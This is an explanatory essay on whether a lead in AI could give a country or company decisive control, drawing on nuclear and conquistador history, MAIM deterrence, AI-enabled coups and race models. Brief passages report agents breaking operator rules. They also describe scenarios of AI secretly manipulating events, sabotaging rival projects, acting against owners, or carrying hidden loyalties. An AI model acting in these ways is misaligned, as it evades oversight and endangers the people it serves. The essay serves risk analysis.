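Other proposals would have countries build advanced AI together. Researchers at Forethought have suggested Intelsat as a model, and others have suggested CERN, where member states jointly fund and govern equipment that none of them would build alone. A joint project can offer all four things in the table: members could read the research, receive copies of the models, use the service and vote on what to build next.

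The location of the hardware then becomes very important, because if every data centre is in one country, that country's government could seize the project in a crisis, whatever the voting rules. The American report of 1946 proposed spreading atomic plants among countries to address this problem, and a joint AI project could do the same with its data centres. Each member would also need its own engineers, trained within the project, or it couldn't use its machines independently.

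A reader in Katja Grace's group pointed out that a member could leave a joint AI project with little more than some thumb drives. A host that seized the project would therefore have less of a monopoly, but stopping a member from starting a secret programme would also be harder.

### Which kinds of sharing remove the lead

A recipient has caught up only when it can make the next version without the funder's help. Money, free products and access to a service don't give it that ability by themselves. They can make everyone better off while preserving the funder's lead, and a funder that controls a service can also cut people off from it. Votes limit how the funder may use its lead, as long as the funder respects the outcome.

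Prompt publication shortens the funder's lead to roughly the time others need to absorb the knowledge. That may leave little lead over rivals with good laboratories and enough equipment. Everyone else would also need the funder to train them and help them acquire the machines until they could continue alone.

Premise 4 is therefore false as a general rule. A funder can share a technology and lose its lead, sometimes to a company it had not considered a rival. But the danger the premise describes is real when the funder keeps the hardware and the research team and offers everyone else a service, which is how most of the public now uses the best AI.

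## From a technological lead to control over rivals

A company or country that can cut others off from the best AI can bargain with them. Premise 3 is the much stronger claim that the leader can turn its lead into control over its rivals before they respond. The United States didn't gain such control in the four years when it alone had the atomic bomb, yet a few hundred Spanish soldiers and their local allies brought down the Aztec and Inca empires.

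### What makes an advantage decisive

An actor with a decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, could dominate the world completely, whether or not it does so. The advantage depends on what everyone else has. As the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

An actor with such an advantage might create a singleton, which Bostrom describes as a world order with the power to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. It need not be a dictatorship. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so might a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent colonies in space were within reach.

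An actor with a decisive strategic advantage might choose not to use it, and countries could gradually agree to form a singleton without any of them having such an advantage. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands of hunters to states and international organisations. The trend is less steady than this suggests, since the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, largely because empires broke up.

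Weaker advantages are easy to mistake for a decisive one. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, defines a "major strategic advantage" as one large enough to threaten a global catastrophe that kills ten million or more people. Several countries already have this advantage, because a large nuclear arsenal is enough, but none of them can use it to rule the world. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, considers whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power in more hands. If AGI mainly spread destructive power, more actors would have a major strategic advantage, and a decisive one would be harder to get because more of them could retaliate.

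Economic dominance doesn't guarantee control over rivals. A country with a decisive economic advantage in Sytsma's sense can still face a poorer rival with nuclear weapons. Control doesn't require economic dominance either. By 1700 European powers ruled much of the Americas and many of the world's important ports, although China and India each still produced about as much as all of western Europe.

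### From lead to control

To get from a technological lead to lasting control, an actor has to do five things:

1. Turn the technology into weapons that work, or into some other means of pressure.
2. Produce enough of them.
3. Be willing to use them.
4. Succeed before its rivals can respond.
5. Hold on to what it has won.

If an actor had an 80 percent chance of completing each of the five steps once it had completed the earlier ones, it would have only a 33 percent chance of completing all five. The odds could be better, since the same AI might help with several steps, but even a very good argument that AI can design new weapons supports only the first step.

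In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale suggests asking what materials a proposed route to control over rivals needs, who could stop it, and what its "breakout time" is, meaning how long someone would have to control a superintelligence for the route to work. Cyberweapons, for example, need only a computer, while nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium.

The breakout time matters mostly relative to the time lead. Suppose a leader six months ahead in AI needs 18 months to build a decisive force of drones. By the time the drones are ready, its rivals have had equally good AI for a year and may be only six months from having the same drones. If the leader needs only six weeks, its rivals are still four and a half months from having the AI when the drones are ready.

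People also disagree about how strong the leader has to be. In Katja Grace's reading group, Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, while a project that spent $100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain. One reader replied that the leader wouldn't have to match the whole world economy, since it could aim to control the most important armies or steal what others produce. Christiano thought it much more likely that other people would seize a dominant firm's assets by force.

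### The American nuclear monopoly

Experts and officials regularly compare superintelligence with the first nuclear weapons, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. It also had by far the world's largest economy then.

The United States had very few bombs, though. The stockpile stood at 2 at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. A team of dozens needed about two days to assemble each of the early bombs. At the start of 1948 the air force had only about thirty bombers able to carry them, and these would have needed bases abroad to reach most Soviet cities.

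In May 1949 a committee of American officers led by General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. But it didn't expect this alone to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. The estimated death toll is well below even Sotala's threshold for a major strategic advantage.

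The Soviet Union had reduced its armed forces from about 11 million people to 3 million, but it still had far more troops near western Europe than the Americans and their allies. Western estimates of Soviet strength were too high because many divisions were short of soldiers. Even so, any American attack would have put western Europe at risk. A member of Grace's group also doubted that losing a few cities would have crippled a country that had recovered from the German invasion, in which it lost much of its army and most of its manufacturing.

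Some people wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly before it ended. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes one option discussed at the time, which was to build up the arsenal, threaten a nuclear attack and carry it out if necessary. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy, and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured striking soon. The US government did neither. In 1950, the air force suspended the head of the Air War College after he said publicly that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to.

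The unspoken threat of atomic attack didn't achieve much either. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, before it had an atomic bomb, and the United States responded by flying in food and coal. The United States also sent bombers to Britain, but they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs.

Meanwhile the lead was shrinking faster than American leaders knew. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, had passed its design to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb was a close copy. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two. American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, which was nearly four years too late. A government that overestimates its lead so badly may put off deciding how to use it until the lead is gone.

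The United States would have had to inspect or occupy the Soviet Union indefinitely to keep its nuclear monopoly. The Baruch Plan proposed inspection by agreement, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

This is good evidence that a unique weapon doesn't automatically give its owner control, but weaker evidence that control was impossible, because the United States never tried to impose it. The monopoly ended before the United States had a large arsenal, so its breakout time was probably longer than its time lead. One of Grace's readers added that a government with even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed probably wouldn't take the gamble, but an AI with no aversion to risk might. Bostrom similarly thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive strategic advantage.

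### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo uses three conquests to argue that a leader doesn't have to be stronger than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the Aztec capital two and a half years later. Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532. Between 1507 and 1515, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized several of the most important ports around the Indian Ocean.

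Their weapons were better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. Kokotajlo says that their guns took two minutes to reload and that they mostly fought with swords. Many of the Spaniards in Mexico replaced their metal armour with Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. Cortés and his men were nearly wiped out several times.

Kokotajlo explains their success by treating conquest as a kind of diplomacy, in which a conqueror persuades people to obey. The conqueror defeats one opponent, gains allies and uses them against the next. Kokotajlo puts the native share of Cortés's army at 98 percent. In Grace's group, he suggested that an AI takeover might likewise look like a world war between human factions, with the AI secretly manipulating events or advising one side.

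The usual reply is that disease accounts for much of the Spanish success in the Americas. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor. An epidemic had probably also killed the Inca ruler before Pizarro arrived, and his sons then fought a civil war over the throne. This makes the American cases much weaker evidence for what a small technical lead can do.

Disease doesn't explain Albuquerque's success, because it gave Europeans no advantage in Asia. But he achieved less than Cortés and Pizarro. The Portuguese mostly held fortified ports and taxed shipping, and didn't rule the large inland states. Albuquerque also failed to take Aden in 1513.

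The local allies also had their own aims. The Tlaxcalans, for example, were enemies of the Aztecs and used the Spaniards against them. Others in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that the Spaniards then left many native rulers in place and took over the existing system of tribute. Establishing direct control took far longer than the conquest, and one participant dated the end of the last native rebellion in Mexico to 1933.

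Asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that about six to twelve other expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Judging the odds only from the famous successes would therefore be a mistake. Still, the Americas had only two empires of that size, and both fell to the first serious attempt to conquer them.

The conquistadors were not first movers in the usual sense, since gunpowder came from China and many other countries had steel and horses. Part of their advantage was surprise. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with Europeans, while the Spaniards had years of experience conquering the Caribbean islands. Governments today can watch the leading AI companies and read about their models, so surprise on that scale would be hard. But a leader with only slightly better technology could still exploit its rivals if they hated each other more than they feared it.

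### Why AI might be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he says that a lead of months could be enough, because AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time. He thinks the advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors would improve missile defence and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

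In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report a related worry that AI could find the submarines and mobile launchers a country relies on to strike back after an attack. They also quote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which says that a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without a collective slowdown.

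If a century of progress took a decade, ten times the normal pace, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of ordinary progress, and armies whose weapons are that close in age are nearly equal. For the lead to be worth 20 years, it would have to last two years, or progress would have to be 80 times as fast as normal. Aschenbrenner expects AI itself to improve very quickly, but he writes that armies without superintelligence would become hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". A rival only months behind would have its own superintelligence before then.

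Overcoming a nuclear deterrent is also difficult because the leader has to stop almost every warhead. Suppose a country has 600 warheads, roughly China's total, and the leader can destroy or intercept 99 percent of them. Six would still get through. For a 90 percent chance of stopping them all, the leader would need about a 99.98 percent chance of stopping each one, assuming that each succeeds or fails independently. A cyberattack on a shared command system could avoid the need to stop each warhead separately.

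The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat a disarming strike even if a superintelligence planned it. A country can add decoys, build more launchers or hide them better without AI as good as the attacker's. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unfounded fear of such a strike could still make a country quick to fire in a crisis.

Aschenbrenner would rather bargain than attack. He wants the United States and its allies to build a clear lead and then offer China a deal. They would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept limits on the spread of the technology. This plan depends on China's trust, just as Drexler's leading force depends on the trust of a rival.

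### How quickly armies change

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites later work by Ding and Dafoe, who consider it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Comparatively slow progress in robotics limits how fast even a very intelligent system could get these weapons built.

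The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that how widely a military innovation spreads depends on its cost and on how much armed forces have to reorganise to use it. For example, Britain was the first to use tanks in battle, in 1916, and in 1940 it and France together had more of them than Germany. Germany won that year's campaign in France because it concentrated its tanks in fast-moving divisions, gave them radios and supported them from the air. A country that leads in AI could fail in the same way if its generals used AI only to speed up their existing planning.

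This objection is somewhat weaker if machines do the fighting. A country with a million autonomous drones could improve all of them with a software update, without retraining a million soldiers. It would still need the drones, and it would have to trust the update enough to install it on all of them at once.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether any single level of AI defeats everything below it. An AI at level 30 might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over a rival at level 15 but not over one at level 29. The leader would then need a large lead, and theft could prevent it from getting one. AI companies are generally thought to reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of computer security, where the top level can withstand the best-resourced states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't think the companies could reach level 4 or 5 with a few months of quick fixes.

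They admit that none of this is conclusive, partly because AI may itself improve security. But these points still make some of the stronger claims hard to accept. For example, an article published by the Lowy Institute puts the winner's period of monopoly at "near infinity". That would require the winner to permanently prevent both theft and independent development in every country that might attempt them.

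### What rivals could do

Rivals can pool their chips and researchers before the leader acts, and Christiano expects coalitions to share technology until at most a handful of factions are left. A coalition also makes it harder to use the conquistadors' method of dividing opponents. But each member may be tempted to make a separate deal with the leader, as the Tlaxcalans did with Cortés.

Rivals could also start a preventive war, meaning an attack on the leader before it becomes too strong. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that such a war would happen or succeed. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. Destroying a few data centres might not end a rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. In 1963 and 1964 the American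 government considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China could test a bomb, but decided against it, even though China could not have struck back at American cities.

But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They consider this most likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They add that misjudgement is a particular danger with AI. Analysts can count planes and missiles, but two governments may disagree about how much an AI system adds to an army's strength, so each could enter a war expecting to win.

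Sabotage is a less drastic option. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrence system called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain it, each major power would threaten to disable any project that came close to building superintelligence. A power would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Powers that expected this response would not try to get far ahead.

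The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side starts a nuclear war because the other would retaliate. A country can usually tell when hundreds of missiles have hit it, but under MAIM it has to notice that a rival is about to gain dominance through AI, and stop it beforehand.

It is difficult to tell from outside whether a data centre houses a dangerous project. Suppose one in 20 suspicious data centres does, and an intelligence service judges each one correctly 95 percent of the time. Among 400 suspicious data centres, it would on average flag 19 of the 20 dangerous ones and 19 of the 380 harmless ones, so half of its alarms would be false. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a country could risk nuclear war by firing missiles at a data centre that it wrongly believes is training the most advanced AI.

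They also expect the milder forms of sabotage to become less effective as projects improve their security, partly with the help of AI. Even in recent wars, countries with strong cyber capabilities have carried out few cyberattacks with very large effects. If only missiles could stop a project, every confrontation would start near the top of the escalation ladder. The threat also works only if the other side believes it, so a government that considers superintelligence a fantasy might ignore the warnings. Others, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, have also questioned whether MAIM would be stable.

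Sabotage would not stop progress for good either. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 11,000 in two years, which are easier to hide or divide among several sites. An attack can also lead the target to continue in secret. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret programme.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless think deterrence deserves further study, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war and they can't tell which risk is greater. Sabotage matters for premise 3 even if it only causes delays. A leader six months ahead loses its whole lead if its rivals disable its only important data centre for six months.

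### Control over the leader's own AI

The leader also has to control the AI that is supposed to give it control over others. Grace points out that if the copies of an AI worked for many different owners, they could together be far more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage.

A leader that kept every copy of its AI systems could still lose control of them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the very fast progress that might produce a decisive lead also makes losing control more likely, because developers have less time to test each system before it helps build the next. In 2026, AI agents from leading companies repeatedly acted outside the limits their operators had set. Rendall and colleagues note that in some cases the agents knowingly broke rules designed to constrain them.

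People may lose control to an AI without it being obvious. Sotala imagines a company whose AI gives such reliably successful advice that nobody will risk their job by overruling it. The company appears to become the dominant world power, while the AI makes the decisions and quietly sabotages other people's AI projects.

Sotala also explains why an AI might act against its owners even when it would probably fail. If it expects a rival AI to overtake it, a small chance of success now may be better than a smaller one later. So a leader with close competitors couldn't assume its AI would cooperate until the AI was far more powerful than people.

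## Who holds power within the leading country or company

If the AI of the leading country or company follows orders, the outcome depends heavily on who gives them. If the United States won a contest in AI, the decision about how to use the victory might fall to American voters, the president, or the owners or chief executive of one company. *The value of moral diversity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that if one country came to dominate the world, political power might go to its citizens or to its rulers. Automation might also concentrate wealth among the owners of capital, because most people can work but far fewer own much capital. For example, if a country's output doubled from 100 to 200 while wages fell from half of output to a tenth, workers' total pay would drop from 50 to 20.

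According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country now earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1 percent. A company would therefore have to grow far more than a large country before it could dominate the world by itself. But a few people might not need that growth if they could take over a country that was already dominant.

### Why rulers have needed other people

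In September 2026 Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, launched the team's blog with an essay on the concentration of power. He wrote that the views were his own, not the company's. He argues that political power has always depended on the cooperation of many people. Soldiers and police use force on a government's behalf, officials carry out its decisions, and taxes on people's work pay for all of them. A ruler can't govern if enough of these people refuse to cooperate.

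AI might end a government's dependence on its people. The government could use autonomous weapons instead of soldiers, automate its offices and raise its revenue from data centres. Ball thinks people could then lose their influence even if they kept voting, because the government would no longer need to bargain with them.

Oil-rich countries provide some evidence on the part of this argument about taxes. Saudi Arabia has long relied mainly on oil revenue, doesn't tax its citizens' salaries, and is an absolute monarchy. Norway also became rich from oil but remained a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found any. So a government that could do without its citizens' taxes wouldn't necessarily stop listening to them. But both countries still need soldiers, police and officials, as every government so far has.

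*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions even if nobody tried to seize power. Economies and states have served human interests because they needed human participation. Once AI does the work better, organisations that keep people in charge lose to those that don't. Companies that profit from this can spend some of the money on influencing politics and public opinion, which makes the change harder to stop. The process might not have a human winner, since executives and ministers would face the same pressure to hand over their decisions to AI.

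### Three risk factors

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. It identifies three risk factors: AI loyal to an institution's leaders, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities. All three depend on AI much more capable than any that existed when the report came out in April 2025.

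A ministry's AI systems or an army's robots might put the head of state's orders above the law, even if nobody was planning a coup when the government introduced them. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a country rushes to deploy military robots during a confrontation with a rival. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which comes first.

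Human soldiers and officials sometimes refuse illegal orders. In August 1991 members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Refusal doesn't always stop an order. In 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than comply, but the next official in line carried out the order. The public outcry still helped to end Nixon's presidency less than a year later. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview by Gultasli, Davidson adds that officials can also question a doubtful order or carry it out slowly. A perfectly obedient AI workforce would do neither, and after a coup the new ruler could use it to replace even the people who had helped.

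An AI system could have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the institution that uses it while secretly working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think this person would most likely be an executive of the company that developed it. If AI systems did most of the development, few people would be able to notice. The hidden loyalty might then pass from one generation of models to the next, and eventually to the systems that the government and the army buy. Detection methods should improve too, but inspectors may have weaker AI than the company they inspect, or too little access to its models.

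**Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials might reserve the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy or develop weapons. They could have respectable reasons for restricting it at first. Davidson told Gultasli that a company might keep its best models for its own research to outpace competitors. He also said that a company or government might withhold a model because it was dangerous, which is the reason Anthropic gave for restricting Claude Mythos Preview. In either case, Davidson says, perhaps only a few hundred or a few thousand people would control a very powerful technology.

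Exclusive access is the only one of these that depends directly on a lead. A president whose army obeys him alone doesn't need better AI than other countries have in order to stage a coup. Competition between AI companies therefore can't remove the danger of a coup, although Davidson and colleagues think the danger would be significantly greater if a single project were ahead of the rest. The country's lead still matters to everyone else, because plotters who seized a country that dominated the world could gain control of much more than that country.

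Davidson and colleagues describe how someone could seize power, but make no claim about how many leaders would want to. They expect pressure on developers to make AI follow the law, and careful testing before armies rely on it.

### Heads of government and heads of companies

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a November post from the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, a writer using the name nonplus estimates a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is a 50 percent chance that both assumptions hold, the chance that they hold and fewer than 25 people gain control is about 11.5 percent.

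These are one author's judgements, with wide ranges. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, so the model can make the guesses consistent with one another but can't correct them.

Heads of government are involved in more than half of the risk that nonplus estimates. The two routes that contribute most are an autocracy getting ahead of the democracies in AI and a democracy's leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8 percent, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government.

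Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a private company is less likely than a government project to end up governing the world, because its home government starts with far more force, can watch what the company is doing, and can take it over or threaten to. A government-led project has no such authority above it, although other countries may resist.

Two disputes in 2026 suggested how governments might use this power. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an opinion essay, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, and Anthropic had to disable both. Anthropic also clashed with the US Department of War because it wouldn't drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme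 AI-driven Power Concentration*, call that dispute a warning shot. Neither possible outcome was entirely comfortable, since either a private company would decide what the military could do with its most capable software, or the government would remove one of the few outside limits on its own use of AI.

The government's advantage over a company depends on noticing the danger in time. Davidson points out that people can see a new data centre being built, but a company could improve its algorithms very quickly without outsiders knowing. The government would also find it harder to step in if its own defences relied on the company's AI, as Cotra fears. Anyone who expects AI research to accelerate quickly and in secret should therefore give a figure higher than 8 percent.

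People in the industry also take the company scenario seriously. In 2017, some of OpenAI's founders worried that a fellow founder could become an AI dictator. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, which relays a report by The Information, Altman described to OpenAI's staff a scenario in which one developer gains overwhelming economic power from self-improving AI and uses it to deprive its rivals of computing hardware. Altman called this outcome terrible, but reportedly also said that OpenAI had to avoid losing ground to its competitors.

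### How 272 experts rated the risk

A larger group has judged a broader version of the risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 with the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after reading one another's reasons. The experts rated the severity of 24 risks on a scale from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance that each would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. They did this once for a world that carries on as before, and once for a world in which governments and organisations take practical, cost-effective precautions. These were the four risks with the highest severity ratings:

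| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The differences in severity are too small to matter. The experts' ranking of these risks by likelihood is also uncertain, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the 18 percent figure runs from 12.1 to 24.8 percent. Power centralisation was among the top three concerns of 23.5 percent of the experts, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent.

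The 18 percent can't be compared with nonplus's 23 percent because Saeri and colleagues' category also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Their survey also counts a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars, about 0.1 percent of what the world produces in a year, as catastrophic. An expert could expect such a loss without expecting anyone to seize power. The survey is better used as evidence that concern about concentrated power extends well beyond the few researchers who study AI-enabled coups.

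The experts also expected precautions to help less with power centralisation, where their estimate fell by about two-fifths, than with competitive dynamics, where it fell by more than half. One expert explained that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which strengthens their position. For most of the 24 risks, the experts gave AI developers and governments the main responsibility for prevention, which in the case of power centralisation means relying on the organisations that stand to gain from it.

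### Remedies and what they cost

Cotra proposes two limits on the power of a leading company. The company would have to sell any model it uses internally to anyone who wants to buy it. It would also have to train its models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them to do otherwise.

Requiring AI companies to sell access to their models would make exclusive access harder to keep. But criminals and hostile states would be among the buyers of a model that excels at breaking into computers, so the version sold would need strong safeguards. The rule would also have to cover price and quantity. Otherwise a company could run ten million copies for itself, sell the use of ten thousand, and comply while keeping a thousand times as much of the AI's work as all its customers together.

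Training AI to obey the law addresses loyalty more directly, and it could restrain a president as well as a chief executive. It works less well where the law is unclear or doesn't cover the case. Davidson and colleagues describe an AI engineer that follows every legal instruction, including unethical ones that later make a coup possible. In a constitutional crisis, courts and ministers may disagree about what the law is. A leader with a large enough majority can change the law, and in an autocracy the law may not restrain the ruler at all. The proposal would therefore do little about an autocracy that overtook the democracies, which is one of the two largest routes in nonplus's estimates.

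Keeping several companies at the same level would give customers and governments an alternative to any one of them. Cotra thinks this would be hard to arrange precisely, and that it conflicts with preventing AI itself from taking over, because a tighter race leaves developers less time for safety. A company six months ahead could spend three months testing its model and still be first, but one two weeks ahead would lose its place. The objection is serious, but a company with a long lead might use the time to get further ahead instead of testing for safety.

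Ball argues that if power were spread as widely as possible, any malicious person could easily harm thousands or millions of others. He prefers a balance in which no single actor or small group can dominate the rest, much as the founders of the United States set the branches of government against one another. Davidson and colleagues similarly say that armies should buy AI from several suppliers. If three suppliers each provided a third of an army's robots, a hidden loyalty in one company's models would affect only that third. But coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so the remaining two-thirds would have to be able and willing to stop a coup by the affected third.

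Cotra says both of her proposals would need a third party to check that companies complied. The inspectors would need to know about models the public has never seen, and each inspector would add to the risk of the company's secrets leaking. But much of the reason for having inspectors is that they could raise the alarm and would be outside the chief executive's control. They would offer little protection against the head of government, however, if they answered only to that person.

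That problem would be worse if the state took over the companies. Linch, one of Cotra's readers, thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and that it could let the executive branch decide which goals the best AI systems are trained to pursue. A single national project might have more time for safety because it would have no domestic competitors, but Davidson and colleagues still advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. By nonplus's estimates, a national project would also give control of the most capable AI to the kind of leader most likely to misuse it.

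## How belief in a winner-take-all outcome shapes a race

A company or government that believes the losers of an AI race will get nothing has a strong reason to hurry, whether or not that belief is true.

Until someone wins a race, only the contestants' belief that it is winner-take-all can affect what they do, whether or not the belief is true. Suppose two companies could each spend another year testing a product, but both think the first to launch will keep the whole market. Both will skip the tests, even if they would in fact end up splitting the market evenly. Business schools once told companies to be first for much the same reason.

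The belief can also help bring about a winner-take-all outcome. A government that thinks the loser of an AI race will be helpless has more reason to disarm its rival if it wins, because it expects the rival would have done the same.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far teams would cut safety to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

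A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds. *e* is the teams' "enmity". If *e* is 0, they don't care who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others pick, an outcome game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and an enmity of 0.5, and both know these values. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win by choosing one just below 0.4. The follower would prefer an almost 40 percent chance of its own success, worth 1, to a 60 percent chance of its rival's success, worth 0.5. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.4. To win now, the follower would have to go below 0.2, but it would gain nothing, since 0.2 × 1 equals 0.4 × 0.5. The leader stays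 at 0.4 and wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

In general, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The same two teams run an 80 percent risk of disaster with an enmity of 1 and no risk with an enmity of 0.1. If the harm to each team from losing is actually 0.1 but both think it is 1, they accept an 80 percent chance of disaster in a race they could have run with no risk.

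In a model of such a race, two equally capable teams take no precautions. This is worrying because leads among the top AI companies have lasted only weeks. The real trade-off between safety and speed is less stark, because some safety work also improves the product, such as preventing an AI agent from deleting its user's files.

Armstrong and colleagues then let chance decide how capable each team is, with every value between 0 and some maximum equally likely. A higher maximum means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. With a maximum of 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

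| | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

More teams usually mean more danger, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. They also suggest reducing enmity by sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. But more teams can lower the danger when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because then only weak teams cut corners on safety, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With a maximum capability of 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent.

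### What rivals know about each other

Surprisingly, the races in the table are safest when teams don't know their own capabilities or their rivals'. A team that doesn't know it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has less reason to take desperate risks.

The Americans hurried to build an atomic bomb partly because they feared that Germany would get one first. By 1942, Germany had given up on building one during the war. If the Americans had known that, they would have had less reason to rush.

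Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, account for both possibilities. In the earlier model, the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, and call a race "decisive" if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. In a model like theirs, a lead of 0.1 might give the leader a 62 percent chance of winning a fairly indecisive race and a 99 percent chance of winning a very decisive one. They find that decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to improve a team's chance of winning.

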